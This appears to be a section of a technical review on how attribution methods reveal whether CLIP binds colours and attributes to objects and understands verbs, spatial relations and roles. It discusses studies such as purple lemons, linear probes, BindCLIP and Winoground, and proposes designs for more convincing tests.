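### Adjective and noun, together or separately

The "hot dog" example showed that integrated Jacobians can't tell a model that needs two words together from one that matches each word separately. The same ambiguity affects every adjective-noun phrase, and it extends to models in which either word is enough, as with "puppy dog". Let $x$ be the cube region, $y_1$ the word "red" and $y_2$ the word "cube", each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

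| Score | Entry for "red" | Entry for "cube" | Score after deleting either word | Three-way effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy_1y_2$ (both words needed) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| $(xy_1+xy_2)/2$ (each counts alone) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $xy_1+xy_2-xy_1y_2$ (either is enough) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |

The entries are the same because the integration path scales both words up together. At a point $\beta$ on that path, the derivative with respect to "red" is $\beta$ in the first model, 1/2 in the second and $1-\beta$ in the third, so its average over the path is 1/2 in all three.

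Deleting a word is enough to distinguish the models. So is a three-way attribution, which takes the score with both words, subtracts the score with each word alone, and adds back the score with neither. (In general it also subtracts the same quantity computed for the picture without the region, which is zero here.) FIxLIP's word-region entries at $p=0.5$ are also 1/2 in all three models, but its entry for the pair of words is 1/2, 0 and −1/2. That entry isn't tied to a particular region, so it is less precise than a three-way attribution when a picture has several objects.

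A positive three-way effect between "red", "cube" and the cube region doesn't prove that the encoder binds the color to the object. The encoder could be responding to the two words anywhere in the caption, in which case the effect would be just as large for "a blue cube and a red ball". Showing binding requires the effect to shrink when "red" describes the ball instead of the cube.

### Which attribute words earn credit on the right object

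The most systematic evidence on the first question comes from a first-order method applied to one phrase at a time. Zhao and colleagues drew Grad-ECLIP heatmaps for phrases such as "red object" and "small object" on 50 images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. They outlined the objects that fit each phrase and compared the outlines with the heatmaps:

| Kind of attribute | Cosine with the outline | Correlation with the outline |
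|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 | 0.042 |
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Material | 0.58 | 0.015 |
| Size | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| Position | 0.28 | 0.011 |

Colour also came first, or within 0.0001 of first, on three other measures, and size and position did worst on all three. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore fairly reliable.

It is less clear how well the maps locate attributes, even colours. A flat map has a cosine of $\sqrt{q}$ with an outline that covers a fraction $q$ of the picture. For an outline covering 8%, that is 0.28, the same as the result for position words. Small objects have small outlines, which lowers the cosine for "small" whatever the map looks like. The correlation, which a flat map does not inflate, is close to zero for every kind of attribute.

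In individual examples, the map for "small cube" hardly differed from the map for "cube", nor did "left red thing" differ much from "red". Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map matched the left sphere. The image encoder receives the position of every patch, so a lack of position information can't explain this. Words such as "left" and "small" require comparing one object with others, whereas a patch can be red by itself.

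The difference between "red" and "left" fits a wider pattern in how much credit words receive. Zhao and colleagues compared the average credit for each of the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions with a human rating of the word's concreteness, which accounted for 32% of the variation. They found no obvious link with word frequency, but they had to count words in ordinary web pages instead of CLIP's captions, and a word can be common in one but rare in the other.

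The attributions can also link a word to a colour it doesn't name. In a photograph of a banana, the heatmap for "banana" mainly highlighted the yellow areas. In a pencil sketch it highlighted the curve, and in a coloured drawing it highlighted the colour again rather than the black outline. These are only three pictures, but they suggest that CLIP matches some nouns largely by colour, which matters for the lemons discussed below.

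### Whether a phrase's map is the sum of its words' maps

Zhao and colleagues also tested how CLIP combines an adjective with a noun. They used 60 COCO photographs, 30 for adjective-noun phrases and 30 for verb-noun phrases. For each, they compared the heatmap of the phrase with three combinations of the single-word heatmaps. These are the average cosines for the adjectives:

| Combination | Phrase fits the picture | Phrase doesn't fit |
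|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two maps | 0.975 | 0.948 |
| Larger value at each patch | 0.962 | 0.932 |
| Product of the two maps | 0.787 | 0.581 |

They conclude that CLIP splits a phrase into words and attends to each. This fits well with one of their examples, a picture of several horses, where the phrase "young horse" strengthened the heatmap on the young one but left the others highlighted.

The low result for the product seems to rule out a model that requires a patch to match both words, but multiplying two maps also produces a sharper map. If "young", "horse" and "young horse" all had the same map, the sum would match it perfectly and the product would not, because squaring shrinks small values more than large ones. The square root of the product would be a fairer comparison.

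Many pictures can't be used to distinguish the two accounts. If a picture contains only a red cube and a blue ball, the sum and the product of the maps for "red" and "cube" both pick out the red cube. The accounts differ when the picture also contains a red ball and a blue cube. The sum is then 2 on the red cube and 1 on both the red ball and the blue cube, while the product is 1 on the red cube and 0 on the other objects. Zhao and colleagues chose their photographs at random, so few are likely to have this structure.

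Their scores for phrases that don't fit are more informative. In the picture of horses, which has nothing white in it, "white" highlighted nothing, and "white horse" produced a map much like that for "horse". Across the photographs, such phrases scored about as high as the noun alone, so a wrong adjective does little to lower CLIP's score. The "white horse" example isn't a binding error, though, because that would involve an attribute that belongs to something else in the picture.

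### Examples from second-order methods

There appears to be no systematic second-order study of attributes, only a handful of examples. The tests of integrated Jacobians against human-annotated boxes use object names, as does the grid test with four photographs.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli give the most relevant examples, using meta-attributions. In MetaCLIP-2, the pair "black" and "dog" has a joint effect on the patches of a photograph that differs from the effect of "dog" alone. In another photograph, "red" has strong credit with a dog's harness, a hydrant and part of a rubbish bin, all of which are red. The word is clearly matched to red regions here, and its credit seems to spread to red things in general rather than to one object.

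The joint effect of "black" and "dog" is a three-way attribution, the kind that can distinguish the models in the table above. Swapping the colours in the caption would show whether the effect depends on "black" being next to "dog".

The heatmap method alone could also have produced the joint effect, because Grad-ECLIP sets negative values to zero. Suppose a patch starts at −0.2 and each word adds 0.2. With negative values set to zero, the patch scores 0 with no words, 0 with either word alone and 0.2 with both. The calculation then gives a joint effect of 0.2, although the two words' contributions to the underlying value just add up. Repeating the analysis with a heatmap method that keeps negative values would rule this out.

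Attributions can also link a caption word to writing in the image, as in the FIxLIP example of "doll" and "dollar" from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues. The colour word "red" in a caption could similarly be linked to the written word "red" on a sign, so images used to test attributes should contain no text.

*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that appears to show a binding error directly. It compared token vectors with patch vectors for a picture captioned "A yellow cylinder and a red cube", and "red" matched the cylinder instead of the cube. The causal mask may explain this, since "red" comes after "cylinder" and so the vector for "red" can absorb information from "cylinder". But the example is weak evidence about CLIP's score, because comparing final vectors directly did worse than a random order in the deletion test on images.

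### Purple lemons

Tests of CLIP's choices show more clearly than these maps whether it binds attributes to objects. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side and asked CLIP for the colour of one of them. They completed the prompt "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with each of five colours and took the highest-scoring colour as CLIP's answer.

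CLIP almost always named the colour of a single object correctly. With two objects, its accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing, and about 80% of the time it named the colour of the other object, for example calling a lemon purple when it was next to an eggplant.

Yamada and colleagues explain this by what each prompt leaves out. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" contributes little, whereas "purple" matches the eggplant, which the prompt otherwise doesn't mention. Made-up numbers show how this would look in integrated-Jacobian tables. Suppose "yellow" or "lemon" is enough to earn 0.3 from the lemon region, and "purple" earns 0.3 from the eggplant region:

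| | "yellow" | "lemon" | Total | | "purple" | "lemon" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon region | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Eggplant region | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

"Purple lemon" scores higher, 0.6 to 0.3, even though the credit for "purple" is on the purple object and the credit for "lemon" is on the lemon. Someone who checked only the location of the credit in the right-hand table would find no error.

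The explanation also predicts that the prompts should score equally when the colours are unusual. If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, the word "lemon" no longer implies the lemon's colour, so "red" and "green" each add new information. Yamada and colleagues generated such pictures, and CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random. A model that bound colours to objects would have chosen red for the lemon.

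The same bias appeared when the attribute was a part, such as the leaves of a plant or the wheels of a car. It also occurs in ordinary photographs. The team examined 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from a standard question-answering benchmark and attributed about half to this bias. That figure depends on their judgement of each mistake.

### Where CLIP loses the binding

If a model chooses the wrong caption, its embeddings may not contain the binding, or they may contain it in a form that the score doesn't capture. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested each encoder separately to find out which is true.

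They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to an embedding without changing the encoder. One probe predicted the colour of the cube from the embedding of a two-object CLEVR picture, and another predicted it from the embedding of the caption. The test combinations had not appeared in training, so the probes could not rely on memorising that cubes are red. They were right for 96% of pictures and 100% of captions, compared with 12% for guessing. Results were similar on two sets of rendered animals, PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE.

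Those percentages somewhat overstate the evidence. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to detect attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders still reached 66% on pictures and 85% on captions. CLIP's advantage over these encoders is therefore 30 points for pictures and 15 for captions, which is smaller than its advantage over guessing but still substantial.

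A second experiment supports the result for images. Every scene contained green spheres and red cubes, and half the scenes also contained one red sphere. Because every scene had red objects and spheres, only its combination of color and shape distinguished the red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected it with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, but CLIP's own comparison of the same images with captions stayed at chance.

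If both embeddings contain the binding, the loss occurs when CLIP compares them. Let $b$ be the right caption, $b'$ the swapped one, and $\delta=h(b)-h(b')$ the difference between their embeddings. The right caption wins if

$$s(a,b)-s(a,b')=g(a)\cdot\delta$$

is positive. The caption probes succeed because $\delta$ contains consistent information about which colour belongs to which object. The comparison fails because that information lies in directions that don't line up with the matching information in the picture's embedding.

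Koishigarina and colleagues tried to align them by applying a single matrix $A$ to the caption's embedding, which makes the score $g(a)\cdot Ah(b)$. They trained only the matrix, using correct captions and captions with swapped words. The table shows the proportion of cases in which each model scores the correct caption higher; guessing would give 0.50. ARO and SugarCrepe are benchmarks of real photographs.

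| Test | CLIP | CLIP with the matrix | CLIP fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| ARO, swapped attributes | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

On the artificial scenes, the matrix nearly solves the problem without adding any information about the picture or caption. This is strong evidence that for two simple objects, CLIP loses the binding in the comparison, not in the encoders. On photographs, the matrix recovers most of what full fine-tuning recovers, but neither gets close to 1, so the encoders may also lack some of the information there. The image encoder clearly has limits, since the accuracy of the picture probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 as the number of objects in a CLEVR scene grew, while the caption probes stayed above 0.8.

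CLIP's score probably also reflects a little binding in photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP chose the correct caption in 62% to 65% of cases on three benchmarks with swapped attributes. Some swaps produce odd captions, which a model could reject without using the picture. But SugarCrepe was designed to avoid such captions, and CLIP did about as well there as on the other two benchmarks.

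Zhang and colleagues tried to improve these results by scoring word-region pairs directly. They first added each noun's vector to its adjective's vector and moved the noun's vector towards its own adjective's. They then averaged each token's similarity to its five most similar patches. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, this raised scores by 5 points on one benchmark, 3 on another and not at all on SugarCrepe. With FG-CLIP, a model trained to match regions with phrases, it raised them by 11 to 20 points. The approach therefore seems to require good patch vectors. It also produces tidier maps, but these are not evidence about CLIP, because adding the vector for "cube" to the vector for "red" moves the map for "red" towards the cube by construction.

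The probe results imply that second-order attributions miss some binding information. Each entry $p_i\cdot w_j$ contains only the part of a word's vector that lines up with the patch's vector, so binding information that the score can't use is absent from every entry. The table therefore describes the score accurately but is a poor guide to what either encoder has represented.

Two further calculations could reveal the missing information. The first is a table for two captions, "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball". Both embeddings come from the same encoder, which avoids the mismatch between encoders. The second replaces $p_i\cdot w_j$ with $p_i\cdot Aw_j$, where $A$ is the trained matrix. This gives the table for the corrected score without any new Jacobians, and subtracting the original table from it would show which words and regions contribute the binding information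 that CLIP's own score leaves out.

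## What they show about matching verbs and relations

A colour belongs to one object, so a word-region entry for "red" at least has the right form. Many verbs and prepositions describe two objects at once. A relation word can contribute three things to the match between a caption and a picture:

- an association with a likely object, as when "eat" matches a cake
- an arrangement, as when "left of" places one object relative to another
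- roles, as when "chases" tells us which animal runs after which

A word-region table, with one word and one region per entry, can directly show an association between a word and a region. It cannot show arrangement or roles, because these are relations between regions.

### The dog and the cat

Suppose a picture shows a dog chasing a cat, and a model scores two captions, "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog". The model gives 0.3 for each noun whose animal is in the picture. It adds another 0.3 if both animals are in the picture, all three content words are in the caption, and the caption has the roles right. The correct caption then scores 0.9 and the reversed one 0.6.

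The bonus is a product of five features, two in the picture and three in the caption. Integrated Jacobians split it equally among the six word-region pairs, so each gets 0.05. The table for the correct caption is:

| | "dog" | "chases" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cat region | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The table doesn't show that the dog is the one chasing. A model that ignores roles and gives every word an extra 0.05 for any animal would have the same table, and it would score both captions 0.9. Subtracting the reversed caption's table from this one does separate the two models, because every cell differs by 0.05 for the original model and by zero for the one that ignores roles. But we still can't tell from six equal differences which animal has which role.

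A real encoder can partly get around this by encoding roles in its vectors. In "the cat chases the dog", the hidden vector at "dog" can represent a dog that something is chasing, and the image encoder can mix information about the cat into the dog's patches. The entry for "dog" and the dog region could then rise when the two roles agree. The causal mask limits this encoding in the other caption, where "dog" comes before the verb and so has the same hidden vector as in "the dog sleeps". Even when an entry rises, we can't tell from its size alone that the roles caused it.

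### Eating cake

The best second-order evidence about verbs concerns association. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Murali Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó applied integrated Jacobians to the scenes from Altmann and Kamide's 1999 eye-tracking experiment. In that experiment, people who heard "The boy will eat" looked mostly at a cake before they heard the word "cake". After "The boy will move", they looked at things that are easy to move, such as a toy train or a ball.

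The experiment has 18 scenes, each with one person or other subject and four objects. Each scene has two sentences that differ only in the verb. One verb fits only the target object, as "eat" fits only the cake, while the other fits all four.

The team computed one table for each complete sentence and added up its columns from the first word to the current one. This gave one map for "The boy", another for "The boy will eat", and so on. They set negative credit to zero, scaled the rest to add up to one, and summed it within a box around each object, with a margin of one patch. The outcome, target preference, is the target's credit minus the average credit of the other objects.

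At the verb and the following "the", target preference was 0.267 higher for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move" (p below 0.001). This estimate pools four models: OpenAI's ViT-B/16, a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, and a ViT-L/14 trained on DFN. Each model also showed the effect separately, with estimates from 0.227 to 0.318. At the noun, when both sentences name the cake, the pooled difference was only 0.033 and not significant. The human data show the same pattern.

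Two baselines help locate the source of the effect. One measures how conspicuous each object is, which can't depend on the verb. The other uses only CLIP's text encoder to compare the sentence so far with a label for each object, such as "cake". It showed a small difference in the expected direction (0.007, p = 0.081). Its scale is much narrower than the four models' scales, so the sizes aren't comparable, but its test statistic was also lower (1.78, against at least 2.63 for the models). The association may therefore be present in the text encoder and become clearer when the picture is included, though the study doesn't test that difference directly.

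The result depends heavily on discarding negative credit. With the raw values, none of the four models showed a significant effect before the noun, and in three of them the estimate had the wrong sign. The team chose to discard negative credit after comparing four treatments on the same 18 scenes, so a new set of scenes would be a fairer test. The finding also concerns where the positive credit falls, not how much "eat" and the cake add to CLIP's score.

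A related concern is that the study excluded a fifth model, the DFN-trained ViT-B/16 mentioned earlier, because it had negative credit on the target. That criterion is close to the outcome the study measures.

Another problem with calling the effect a prediction is that a word's credit can depend on later words. The team justifies the running sums by the causal mask, which keeps "cake" out of the hidden vector at "eat", but a word's credit also depends on the Jacobian of the final embedding, which draws on the whole sentence. In the worked example with $h(y)=(y_1,\;y_1y_2)$, half of the second coordinate's credit goes to $y_1$, and this half disappears if the later word $y_2$ is missing. The credit for "eat" could similarly depend on the "cake" that follows. Both sentences end in the same noun, which controls for some of this, but encoding only "The boy will eat the" and computing a new table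 would remove the problem entirely.

Two scenes show what the method can and can't detect. After "The woman will bathe", the best model's attributions fell on the woman instead of the baby, which is reasonable because "bathe" without an object usually means bathing oneself. After "The chef will slice", the model failed to find the fish, even when the sentence named it.

The team's main caveat is that the models may simply associate "eat" with cake, because the two often occur together in captions. Only the verb changes between the sentences, so the design can't distinguish this association from a prediction based on the whole sentence. The human experiment has the same limitation, and the team thinks associations are a likely basis for prediction in people too. They suggest keeping the verb and changing who acts, or using two edible objects, only one of which is strongly associated with "eat".

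The most cautious reading is that the attributions show an association, which doesn't require the model to know who eats what. "The cake will eat the boy" might move credit to the cake just as well. CLIP's choices fit this reading. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP is 77.6% accurate on items that test the verb, but only 57.9% accurate on items that swap subject and object. A model can often solve the verb items by checking whether the picture looks like the named action, as with the object-swap captions earlier.

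### Left and right

A word-region table could contain a pattern that looks like knowledge of how objects are arranged. If "left" had positive credit with the patches in the left half of a picture, the map would look sensible for "the dog to the left of the cat". But it would look equally sensible for "the cat to the left of the dog", and it would fail if both animals were in the right half. Even this crude pattern seems to be weak, since position words hardly changed Grad-ECLIP's heatmaps.

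CLIP's scores show little sensitivity to arrangement either. An early controlled test comes from Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *ReCLIP*, who generated scenes of simple solids in the style of CLEVR. CLIP had to choose between "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same phrase with "right", or between two pictures for one phrase. In the control task, the wrong caption named an object that wasn't in the scene. The ranges cover six versions of CLIP:

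| Task | Spatial | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two captions | 43–53% | 90–96% |
| Choose between two pictures | 49–52% | 94–97% |

Guessing would give 50%. The high control results rule out the explanation that the artificial scenes or phrasing were too unfamiliar. Subramanian and colleagues therefore used CLIP only to find the objects, and used a fixed rule to compare the centres of their boxes. One could do the same with a word-region table by finding the dog in one column and the cat in another. The rule would then make the comparison, so the result would show nothing about CLIP's score.

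Later tests on photographs gave similar results. In *Flow-CLIP*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP scored 46.9% and 46.7% on two sets of spatial captions. When they shuffled the images so that the captions no longer matched, it scored 46.5% and 50.2%, so having the right image made little difference.

Part of the loss occurs in the text encoder. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one word in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and checked whether a classifier could read the new word from the vector at the end marker. They compared this with a classifier that saw only word counts. For one-sentence captions, CLIP's vector kept 98% of the word-count signal for colours but only 52% for spatial relations. The information was almost perfectly readable at the relation word's own position, which is unsurprising because the word itself is there.

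They also exchanged the two nouns, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". A classifier distinguished original captions from exchanged ones with only 57.4% accuracy, and some of that may come from one order being more plausible. By contrast, Koishigarina and colleagues' probes could identify from the caption's embedding which colour belonged to which object. If the embedding barely represents which object is on which, no attribution of the score can recover that relation from it.

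### Removing the pairing in BindCLIP

The patch and token vectors inside CLIP may still hold enough information for a different scorer to use. In *BindCLIP*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoders and trained a scorer with about 520,000 parameters on top. For each pair of candidate captions, the scorer builds a table that matches tokens to patches. The weight each token can distribute and each patch can receive is capped, which limits how much two words can overlap on the same region. The scorer then calculates where the disputed words' weight lies in the picture, including its position relative to the content that both captions share.

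To find out what the pairing contributes, Song and colleagues kept the trained scorer and replaced each entry with the value implied by its row and column totals, as in the proportional table that gave 0.15 for every pair in the dog-and-frisbee example. This removes only the information about which token goes with which patch, because every token and patch keeps its total.

Average accuracy on eight types of caption change fell by 9.5 points. It fell by 4.7 to 14.3 points on each of the four spatial types, but by at most 2.6 on replaced objects, replaced attributes, swapped roles and negation. On ARO's photographs, removing the pairing lowered accuracy by 0.97 points for relations and raised it by 0.88 for attributes.

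These results support the idea that judging arrangement requires matching words to regions. The small loss for replaced attributes is less informative, because a scorer can reject an attribute that is absent from the picture without doing any matching. The ARO items are a better comparison because their wrong captions swap two attributes that are both present, but the differences on those items are only about one point.

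BindCLIP computes its own score rather than attributing CLIP's. Its training included spatial captions, and it receives the coordinates of every patch directly. The ablation therefore shows how BindCLIP uses its table, but not whether CLIP's own score uses any such pairing. The improvement is also small on the strictest spatial test, where a model must get both arrangements of the same two objects right. CLIP got both right for 4 of 410 pairs, and BindCLIP for 17.

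Token-patch matching doesn't guarantee better spatial judgements either. Flow-CLIP also adds a trained local term to a score from frozen CLIP encoders. It did 7.2 points better than a trained scorer without that term on captions with swapped attributes, but 1.4 points worse on one of the spatial sets. Unlike BindCLIP, Flow-CLIP averages over the tokens' matches in its local term without calculating the matched regions' relative positions.

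### Roles in pairs of pictures

Attribution studies have examined roles less than arrangement. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) gives a suggestive example, in which a picture generated from CLIP for the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" showed a big kitten chasing a small dog.

Larger tests use Winoground, a set of 400 items that each have two pictures and two captions made of the same words. Anudeep and Poddar (2026) report in *Where Compositionality Hides* that CLIP's ViT-B/32 version scored the correct caption higher for both pictures in 31% of items. For items that swap relation words, the figure was 22.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The full test also requires the correct picture to score higher for each caption, and CLIP passed it for only 6% of the relation items. One of the items it failed reverses who kisses whom.

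The 6% exaggerates the problem, though. One picture often scores higher than the other with both captions, which is enough to fail the full test. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the two pictures and $b$ and $b'$ their captions. A fairer measure of whether the model links the right pictures and captions is

$$R=s(a,b)-s(a,b')-s(a',b)+s(a',b')$$

A general preference for one picture or caption cancels out. Anudeep and Poddar use half of this quantity and find it positive for 64.5% of all Winoground items, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP therefore has some information about how the words combine, but these items include many kinds of exchange, and there is no separate figure for roles.

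### What a convincing test would need

$R$ has the same form as $D$, the four-score difference that integrated Jacobians decompose, except that the second picture and caption replace the black image and the padding. Using the second picture and caption as references would therefore give a table whose entries add up to $R$. In the model with the role bonus, $R$ is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.6, and in a model that ignores word order it is zero. No published study appears to have computed such a table for relations, although doing so only requires changing the references.

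Both pictures should have the same objects in the same places, with the dog on the left and the cat on the right. If both animals face right, the dog is chasing the cat, and if both face left, the cat is chasing the dog. The test also needs mirror images of both pictures, because otherwise a model could succeed by linking the first noun to a direction.

The captions need a similar control. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about images, independently varies the role in the picture, the grammatical role and the order of the nouns. In "The cat is chased by the dog", the chaser comes last. A model that treats the first noun as the chaser will get active sentences right but passive ones wrong. For the table, each passive sentence should have another passive sentence as its reference, so that the tokens line up.

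Even then, the table would divide a joint effect among pairs. Measuring the joint effect requires a higher-order attribution. Meta-attributions can measure how two words together affect one patch, but a role involves two regions. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli leave higher orders to future work, warning that these take more computation and are harder to read. Using FIxLIP on a picture with a sign, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues found that two patches showing different parts of a written word interacted strongly with each other and with the caption's word "town", which may reflect a three-way interaction.

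Considering every combination would be impractical, since ViT-B/16 with a ten-token caption has 191,100 combinations of one token and two patches alone. If the only parts are the dog and cat regions and the three content words, there are just 4 masked pictures and 8 masked captions, so 12 encodings give 32 scores. Adding or subtracting each score according to how many parts are missing isolates the five-way effect. In the imaginary model, this effect is 0.3 for the correct caption and zero for the reversed one.

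In CLIP, a nonzero five-way effect would be little evidence on its own that the model matches roles, because scaling the embeddings to length one creates joint effects among all the parts. The effect must also be larger when the roles in the picture and caption agree than when they don't. Testing this requires computing the effect for all four combinations of picture and caption and combining the results as in $R$.

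The regions should also include areas outside the objects' boxes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text about pictures. Swapping the vectors of two coloured squares, together with the strips of background around them, made the model answer as if the squares had changed places. The paper concludes that background patches carry part of the information about left-right order. A test that covers only the dog and the cat could miss that information.

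Finally, the test needs a model known to distinguish the roles better than CLIP. If CLIP hardly distinguishes them, a flat table could mean that there is nothing to find or that the method can't find it. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with altered captions, is a reasonable candidate. Wei and colleagues report that it chooses correctly for 75.5% of captions with exchanged objects, against 61.6% for CLIP. Part of its 81.1% on ARO's relations comes from a bias toward certain captions, since it still reaches 66.4% when every item has the same unrelated picture. $R$ removes that bias. If the credited regions matter for the roles, covering them should reduce $R$ more than covering other regions of the same size.
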